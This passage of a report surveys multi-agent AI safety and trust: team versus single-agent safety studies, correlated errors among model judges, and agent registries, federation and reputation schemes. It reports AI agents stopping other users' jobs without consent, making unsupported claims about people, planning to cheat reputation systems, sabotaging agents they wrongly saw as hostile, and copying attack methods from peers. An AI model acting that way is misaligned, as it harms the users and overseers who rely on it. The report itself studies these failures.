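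Teams running Mythos Preview caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent running the same model. The gap was about one point for Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. How safely a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how safely it will behave in a team on another task.

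Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having the programmers review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Reviews by the manager or by dedicated reviewers did not reliably help either. The table shows how much other arrangements improved on the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
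|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12 points, not statistically significant | 4 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26 points | 2 points, not statistically significant |
| A safety specification written by the manager | 15 points | 5 points |
| Both the lead and the specification | 32 points | 9 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 points | 12 points |

A higher score is not always better, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case but at four times the target cost. The researchers therefore used the single agent's choice as their standard.

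The team's agents tested the finished sepsis program less often than the single agent did and were less likely to fix the harm they found. These differences statistically account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result was not significant. Debian's crowded key-signing party had the same weakness. A named lead helps because at least one agent is explicitly responsible for the whole result and has the authority to change it.

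### One agent for everyone or one each

Srinivasan's teams had a common goal, but agents in a market act for different principals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Their 77 scenarios covered four kinds of shared resource: a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The table gives results for two Claude models when team agents could message one another.

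| Task and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as paying more than an equal share. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

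With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between four and seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better group results, so a score based only on those results would reward agents that override their peers.

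The agents also made claims about people that their information did not support. In more than half of the Claude teams' group orders and bookings, at least one agent did so. A language model identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

A coordinator was not always necessary. In the clinic, three extra instructions, including a rule against merely offering urgent patients alternatives, raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator, which did not have those instructions. In the group orders, agents often completed the purchase before reading messages that had already arrived. When a program blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged and 47% when only a lead agent could check out.

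### Mistakes that models share

Suppose the booking agent asks five peers whether Alder's documents are genuine, and each peer is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2+5(0.2)^4(0.8)+(0.2)^5\approx 5.8\%$$

If all five always err together, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so asking five peers is no better than asking one.

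Real models fall between these extremes. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers to a question was better.

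| Panel | Number of judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven developers' models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Because the correlation between the judges was 0.39, adding more of them could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

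Using the same formula, Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges. This comparison is biased in people's favour because the study treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people make would not count as one.

Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although nobody had publicly reported a link between them. It also reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

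Voting can discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

This weakens the main argument for computing trust locally, which is that one authority's error cannot harm everyone. Suppose 1,000 firms have their own agents, each of which believes 5% of false offers. If the agents err independently, a false offer fools about 50 firms. If they all run the same model and err together, one false offer in 20 fools all 1,000. Alder can also rent the model and test offers in private. If each offer has an independent 5% chance of working, Alder has about a 90% chance of finding one that works within 45 tries. The developer of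 the shared model has in effect set a common policy for all the firms, even though no central operator chose their suppliers.

The effect is much smaller if peers report outcomes instead of opinions. Five agents running the same model may all misread Alder's documents in the same way, but if each has booked rooms with Alder, they have five separate observations of whether the rooms existed. The booking agent should therefore give more weight to completed bookings than to impressions. A pooled score that needs an honest majority has a related weakness, because honest raters who make the same mistake can form a wrong majority.

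### What a coordinator can fix

Paliskara's coordinators and Srinivasan's safety leads did better than ordinary teams running on the same models. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents that cheated, yet it rejected nearly all their cheats. Adding a new role can therefore help a group of identical agents when the group's problem is scattered information, conflicting incentives or unclear responsibility.

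Giving a coordinator better information helps much less when its underlying model misjudges the evidence. If the model mistakes forged documents for genuine ones 20% of the time, a coordinator running on that model will make the same mistake about as often as five peers that err together.

Adding different kinds of models to a panel can make the errors more independent, but this helps only if the added models are accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. But its accuracy was 91.5%, slightly below the 93.3% of the three-model panel in the table, because the small models were worse judges.

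Sometimes giving agents different inputs is enough to improve their coordination. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests among shared resources. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 7.25 out of eight jobs when each agent's instructions contained a different number, but 5.12 when all nine agents had the same number. Haiku, another model, made the same choice in every condition.

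Ordinary software can check an agent's actions without sharing a language model's blind spots. One example is the program that blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages. Vaid similarly recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. A payment limit in the firm's own software would cap losses from the booking agent even if the agent and all its peers believed Alder.

### From teams to open networks

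Most of these experiments involve a few agents working briefly on a shared task, usually with the same model throughout. An open network will contain more varied models and instructions, so Anthropic expects agents there to behave less alike than in its tests. But the correlations between different developers' models suggest this variety will help less than it seems to.

Strangers also have more reason to deceive one another. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested whether seller agents would exploit a reputation system without being told to. All of them planned to cheat at the end, when they no longer needed a good reputation. About 23% planned to exploit differences in the value of deals, and 16% planned to exploit the delay before ratings caught up. These were stated plans rather than completed frauds, but they targeted weaknesses that Kerr and Cohen exploited with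 hand-written strategies.

Agents can also become hostile without any intention to cheat. Anthropic had three agents convert the same program to three different languages, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage their work. Agents running Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98% of runs, while in most runs with two older models the conflict ended by force or did not end.

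The remedies are harder to transfer to open networks than the failures are. A project manager can appoint a safety lead, but nobody can appoint one for an open network, and Paliskara and colleagues accept that a lead is not always available. A firm can still give its own agent strict instructions and limits, but it cannot impose them on Alder's agent.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents used attack methods that other agents had posted on a message board, and cites no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group. The incident shows that agents outside the laboratory can adopt harmful methods from their peers, as agents did in Vaid's experiments. However, these agents all belonged to one company, so the incident does not show how strangers would behave.

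## Agent registries and shared rules between organisations

In most of those experiments, the researchers put the agents in touch with one another. In an open market, the booking agent has to find suppliers itself and check that an agent calling itself Birch really belongs to Birch. A registry, a directory that binds agents' names to keys, addresses and other facts, can help with both, but it may do nothing about an agent that cheats.

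### Five directories compared

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registry designs. Two of them belong to protocols that many developers already use. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to tools and data. The MCP Registry is a central list of the servers that offer these tools. A publisher logs in with an account at GitHub, a code-sharing site. To use a name based on a domain, the publisher must also place a code in that domain's public records. The registry stores only descriptions, and the programs stay on other sites. An entry under birch.example therefore shows that somebody who controlled the domain published it, but the registry does not scan the program.

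In Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes an Agent Card on its own domain, so the protocol does not need a central list. The card is a short file at a fixed place on the domain that lists the agent's skills and explains how to log in. Birch writes its own card, so the card is only as reliable as Birch. Allen and colleagues call such cards self-claims and ask who vouches for their accuracy.

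AGNTCY's directory, designed partly by Cisco engineers, is spread over many servers. A search for a skill first returns the hashes of matching records, then the servers that hold copies. An altered copy no longer matches its hash, so the booking agent can safely fetch a record from a server it does not trust. A signature shows who published the record. The signatures rely on a service called Sigstore, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this partly centralises trust.

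Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a directory for use inside a company. Agents that staff build with certain Microsoft tools appear in it automatically, and administrators manage them much as they manage employees' accounts. Singh and colleagues had too little technical documentation to assess it fully.

The NANDA Index, which researchers at MIT are helping to build, holds a signed record of at most 120 bytes for each agent. The record points to a longer file of "AgentFacts", where outside issuers can sign statements about what the agent can do or which audits it has passed.

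| Directory | What an entry proves | What it leaves unproved | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Control of a GitHub account and, for some names, a domain | That the tool is safe | The registry's operator, though apps keep their own copies |
| A2A Agent Card | That whoever controls the domain published the card | That the agent has the skills it lists | The agent's owner |
| AGNTCY | Who published the record, and that nobody has altered it | That the description is true | Each server, for its own copy |
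| Entra Agent ID | That a company has the agent in its directory | How the agent treats outsiders | The company's administrators |
| NANDA | Which issuers signed which claims | That the issuers are careful and honest | Each issuer, for its own claims |

NANDA's credentials often last less than five minutes, so a revoked agent soon has no valid credential to show. But an agent that must always have a valid one then needs at least 288 a day, and a million such agents would need about 3,300 a second in total. If an issuer went offline for ten minutes, all its agents would be left without valid credentials.

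The comparison favours distributed designs, and several of its authors are building NANDA or AGNTCY. It gives NANDA's revocation time as under a second but reports no test. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still described NANDA as under development. NANDA plans to show reputation signals, such as accuracy and incident counts, drawn from agents' reports about one another. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could collude to inflate these signals, and that no operator would be accountable for the result.

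### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) combines domain names with certificates and a public log. Its *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes ANS as an open draft specification with software that developers can already run.

1. **Naming.** Birch chooses a domain it controls, such as agent.birch.example. The ANS name adds a version number, as in v1.0.0.agent.birch.example.
2. **Registration.** A Registration Authority records the agent under that name, tied to the domain and to a certificate for the agent's key.
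3. **Logging.** The registration goes into a transparency log, like the ones for web certificates, and produces a receipt that others can check offline.
4. **Checking.** When the booking agent connects, it can confirm that the identity belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that the other side holds the key.

The domain gives Birch a name it can keep when its keys change. The certificate stops Alder from passing as Birch by copying the name, because Alder cannot sign with Birch's key. The log makes it hard for an authority to register a false Birch in secret.

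The log helps only if somebody reads it. A thief who took over Birch's domain for an hour might be able to register a new key under Birch's name, and that key would pass the checks. The entry would be public, but a small hotel agency is unlikely to watch the log more closely than Cloudflare did.

An offline receipt also cannot show what happened after it was issued, so the booking agent needs fresh information to learn that a registration has ended. If buyers accept a status up to a day old, and Alder takes three bookings a day at $1,900 each, Alder could collect $5,700 after losing its registration.

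According to its own summary, ANS establishes identity, while "applications still decide what a peer may do". Alder can register truthfully, just as Birch can, and pass every check. It can also register its fifty invented customers if it buys fifty domains, which would cost $500 a year at $10 each. The three checks do not establish which company owns a domain, or whether the company has authorised its agent to sign contracts.

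Developers can run a Registration Authority and a log on their own computers. This makes the design easy to test, but anyone can then set up an authority, so relying parties must agree on whose registrations to accept. In practice they will need something like a browser's root store, and someone to maintain it.

### Directories in late 2026

A directory can list an agent without having any rule for expelling it. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined five protocols, including MCP, A2A and ERC-8004, and found that none had a full procedure for admitting and removing members. In A2A, an agent "exists" as soon as its owner publishes a card. The May 2026 version of A2A lets developers add extensions, which could supply membership rules, but Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had proposed an extension for this purpose. Amazon's commercial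 agent registry had access rules and audit records but no trust scores.

These gaps are less serious than they sound, because the protocols were built for other purposes and a marketplace can add its own membership rules. But if every marketplace does this separately, expulsion from one will have no effect in the others.

Search is developing faster. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), a proposal from August, would let each owner describe a tool or agent on the owner's own domain. Separate search services would index the descriptions, and a language model could query a service instead of reading every description. The services could rank results by signals such as the publisher's identity and usage patterns. Publishing would stay decentralised, but a popular search service would have considerable power through its rankings. Attackers can also exploit usage figures, as ClawHub's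 false download counts show.

Agents are also filling these directories. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute showing that the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If a listed tool skews its price comparisons or copies the data it receives, there may be no review board to remove it.

### Who can exclude or revoke an agent

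Reid and colleagues' three tiers of governance show why the same directory entry can be much more useful in one setting than in another.

| Setting | Who can exclude an agent | Who can revoke its credentials | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | That organisation | Reliable tests of how the agents behave together |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | The platform, or the members under their agreement | The organisation or shared body that issued them | By default, a joint record and joint tests |
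| No central governor | Nobody; each party can only refuse to deal | Each issuer, with no reliable way to tell everyone | A widely trusted issuer, a common way to halt failures, and reputation that resists false identities |

When one organisation runs all the agents, it can shut down any of them. But if it stops a supervising agent, any helper agents the supervisor started may keep working. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the stop order down to every helper and giving each one a time limit, so that a helper that misses the order still stops eventually.

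A firm can also be wrong about which tier it is in. Suppose Birch builds a service agent for human customers. Once a customer sends their own agent, Birch is dealing with a program that it doesn't control and hasn't tested against, even though Birch has changed nothing.

When several organisations work under agreed rules, the members may write the rules together or a marketplace may set them, but each organisation still controls only its own agents. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in its own system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller's agent has done nothing wrong, and the buyer has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

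The buyer had revoked the permission correctly, but its agent did not notice. Checking the permission immediately before signing would have prevented the purchase. A cooling-off period set by the marketplace would have given the buyer time to cancel it.

Disputes are hard to settle when each organisation keeps its own log. Reid and colleagues propose that members sign records of what their agents did, so that no member can later change its account unnoticed. A signature does not prove that the account is true.

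No central authority governs agents on the open internet, but a firm whose agent has been cheated can stop dealing with the cheat and warn others. Allen and colleagues point out that on a blockchain, no operator can suspend an agent or reverse a payment. A firm's most dependable controls are therefore those it places on its own agent, such as a spending cap.

Identity coverage is also patchy, because a commercial platform can issue credentials to the agents it hosts but has little reason to issue them to agents running elsewhere. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the one Let's Encrypt filled on the web by issuing free certificates automatically. No such issuer exists for agents. Issuers also cannot easily announce that a credential has been revoked, because they do not know everyone who might rely on it. Short expiry dates reduce this problem, but Reid and colleagues think they are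 poorly suited to long-running agents.

Much of this is still a forecast. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, most used agents internally or for narrow tasks with outside customers, and few deliberately connected agents with one another. Several examples for the open tier are hypothetical.

### What federation costs

Federation lets strangers deal with one another without a single global authority. If the hotel associations of 20 countries wanted to accept one another's members, they would need 190 negotiations to reach a separate agreement between every pair. They could instead hold one negotiation over a common set of rules, but all 20 would have to accept it.

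Changes are slow for the same reason. If each association independently has a 90% chance of approving a new rule within a month, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Majority voting would be much faster, but up to nine associations would have to follow a rule they had rejected. Agreeing on technical standards also takes time. The Web Bot Auth working group took almost 11 months to adopt its first document.

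Organisations can reach an agreement and still apply different standards. One association may call a hotel "verified" after a visit, and another after an exchange of emails. Reid and colleagues describe the same problem when two companies' agents exchange fields such as "deadline" and "authorised" in the correct format but understand them differently. Suppliers of agent software add to the problem when they adopt incompatible identity systems, which no institution has yet taken responsibility for connecting.

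The most serious cost is that a cheat can choose which member to approach. Suppose 19 associations wrongly admit a false applicant 1% of the time, and the twentieth does so 30% of the time. The average is only 2.45%, which looks respectable. But Alder will apply to the twentieth, and if it can try five times under different names, its chance of getting in at least once is

$$1-0.7^5\approx 83\%$$

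If the other 19 accept that association's members without question, their own careful checks do nothing to keep Alder out.

They could expel the lax association, but this would also cut off its honest hotels, as removing DigiNotar did to its customers. A gentler remedy is to limit what each association can vouch for. If the twentieth association could certify only hotels in its own country, Alder could not use its certificate to sell rooms elsewhere. The booking agent could also check which association signed a certificate and pay less in advance when it has doubts. That protects the firm but gives up some of the convenience federation was meant to provide.

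### A trusted provider, or results anyone can check

SAGA, a security architecture from 2025, is centralised. Users register their agents with a Provider, which stores each agent's contact details and its owner's rules about who may reach it, and helps agents enforce those rules. Birch could accept enquiries from travel agents' software and refuse everyone else. The Provider can also stop helping an agent once its owner has withdrawn it. *Trust Without Trusting* describes this kind of enforcement as strong within one administrative domain but objects that it depends on a party everyone has to trust. Two rival marketplaces could find it hard to agree on that party, because each would want the role.

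*Trust Without Trusting* proposes instead to let outsiders recompute results from published data. Suppose several travel marketplaces agree on common admission rules and want to know whether the agreement has broad support. The proposal treats the support as established only if five conditions hold at once. For a live network, the targets are

- at least 101 relying parties that pass a test for false identities;
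- at least four independent groups among them;
- no party with more than 10% of the voting weight;
- no group with more than 33% of the total; and
- 31 days since publication of the thresholds, without a valid objection.

Anyone with the data can run the same calculation and get the same answer, so no single office can misreport the result. The five conditions do not cover whether a marketplace was right to exclude Alder, which is a separate check.

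Recomputing a result does not correct its inputs, so if the registry publishes a false trust score, everyone will reproduce the same wrong answer. At first, outsiders must also sign a data-processing agreement to get the data they need to check results. A later version would use cryptographic proofs to remove this requirement, but it does not exist yet.

The test for independent groups may be too generous. It puts two parties in one group if the sets of parties that endorse them overlap by at least 0.8. If overlap is measured in the usual way, as the number of shared endorsers divided by the total number of distinct endorsers, two parties with ten endorsers each and eight in common score only 8/12, or 0.67, and would count as independent. An attacker with many identities could arrange such overlaps, so most of the protection would have to come from the separate test for false identities.

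No determined attacker has tried to defeat that test. In June 2026 the registry had only dozens of agents, and the organisation behind the proposal was its only operator. The five-condition calculation worked on a test network, but parts that a live network would need were still missing.

### Signed statements from several issuers

A supplier can also present evidence from many sources. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each about a particular skill or job. Birch might show a licence from its trade association, proof of cover from an insurer, and statements from three customers that it delivered their group bookings. The booking agent could ignore credentials from any issuer it did not recognise.

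The same method can cover subcontracted work. Suppose the firm's agent hires Birch, and Birch hires a local agent to inspect the hotel. Birch checks the inspection, signs a statement about it, and sends the statement to the firm with its own work. The firm checks both. If the inspection was bad, the firm has a claim against Birch, and Birch has one against the inspector.

The firm must therefore trust Birch's judgement of other agents, which is the problem PGP users face when they rely on somebody else's signatures. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify how well Birch monitors its subcontractors. That might work, but the firm would then depend on an authority again.

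Portfolios also leave out failures. A customer whose rooms did not exist will not sign a statement of success, and Birch would have no reason to show a statement of failure. If Alder has delivered three bookings and failed to deliver thirty, its portfolio could look identical to that of a newcomer with three successes. The booking agent can tell the two apart only by checking a record that Alder does not control, such as a shared complaints file.

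### Companies and governments as issuers

For a large payment, the firm may care more about whom it can sue than about the agent. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes for companies and other organisations. In the digital version of this system, GLEIF authorises issuers to sign credentials for organisations, and an organisation can then sign credentials for people in named roles. If the scheme covered agents, Birch could sign a statement that its agent may accept bookings of up to $5,000.

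Such a credential would tie the agent to a real legal entity and show the limits of the agent's authority, and the basic ANS checks do neither. It would also make false customers more expensive to create. If setting up each company and getting its credential cost $200, Alder's fifty customers would cost $10,000, twenty times as much as fifty domains.

But a registered company can still be a shell company. Alder may have genuine papers but no assets and a director who cannot be found. A private person who runs an agent at home may have no company, so a market that required these credentials would exclude many honest users.

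Governments could reach those people because they already register individuals as well as companies. A state could issue agent identities much as it issues vehicle registrations, and could make false registration a crime. According to *Trust Without Trusting*, Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents calls for each agent to have a verifiable digital identity and a record of who authorised its actions. Requiring identities is a smaller step than creating a public office to issue them.

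The main objection is the power this would give the state. An office able to disconnect fraudsters' agents could use the same power against journalists, and anyone with no other way to prove an agent's identity would have no alternative. Governments would also have to recognise one another's registrations for foreign agents, and a fraudster could register in whichever country checked least. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding may be best placed to build a common identity system, but none has taken this on.

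In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to *Trust Without Trusting*, a related concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre starts from the problem that companies commonly treat agents as generic service accounts, without identities, permissions or accountability of their own. If the booking agent shares an account with the firm's payroll software, the log may not show which one made a payment, and disabling the account to stop the agent could also stop people's wages.

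Fixing this would be useful, and better internal records would also help settle disputes with outsiders. But the concept paper concentrates on agents inside one enterprise, the setting that already has the most controls, where an administrator knows who runs each agent and can delete its account. Giving the booking agent a separate account does not help Birch decide whether to accept its orders, and it gives the firm no information about Alder. The concept paper also only proposes a project, so no one is obliged to adopt the results.

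### Whether trusted authorities always return

Many of these proposals end up relying on somebody to vouch for agents or to judge those who vouch. Allen and colleagues argue that many ways of making reputation practical amount to setting up trusted authorities, which undermines the claim that a system is "trustless". ERC-8004, for example, leaves the defence against false identities to relying parties and outside services. Defences based on social graphs don't need an identity issuer, but *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that attacks at the edge of a network can defeat one family of them.

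The best counter-example so far uses payments. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments by agents on 16 blockchains over 157 days. Its system rates a supplier by following chains of payments outward from the buyer's own trusted network. If the booking agent has often paid a hotel, and that hotel's other customers also pay Birch, Birch gets a rating. Payments among Alder's fifty customers do not help Alder unless other payments connect those customers to suppliers the booking agent uses. One of the system's three versions uses maximum flow.

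In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings seen by 813 buyers cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending. Manipulation was about 23 times as hard as with a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. No authority issues identities or reviews complaints in this system, so Allen and colleagues' objection does not apply to every rating system.

But the protection may be too weak for the hotel booking. The payments totalled $6.1 million, or about nine cents each. If the 20% figure held for a buyer that had spent $1,000, Alder could distort the buyer's ratings for about $200 and then take $1,900 in one booking. A payment also shows only that somebody bought something, not that the rooms existed. A buyer with no payment history would need another source of trust for its first purchases.

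The money agents use may also depend on an authority. Allen and colleagues report that the payment systems now emerging for agents mostly use digital tokens pegged to the dollar. Circle, where Ramji and colleagues work, issues one of the largest of these tokens. It can freeze tokens and does so when authorities request it under sanctions, so it could stop an agent from paying or being paid even if no registry had expelled the agent.
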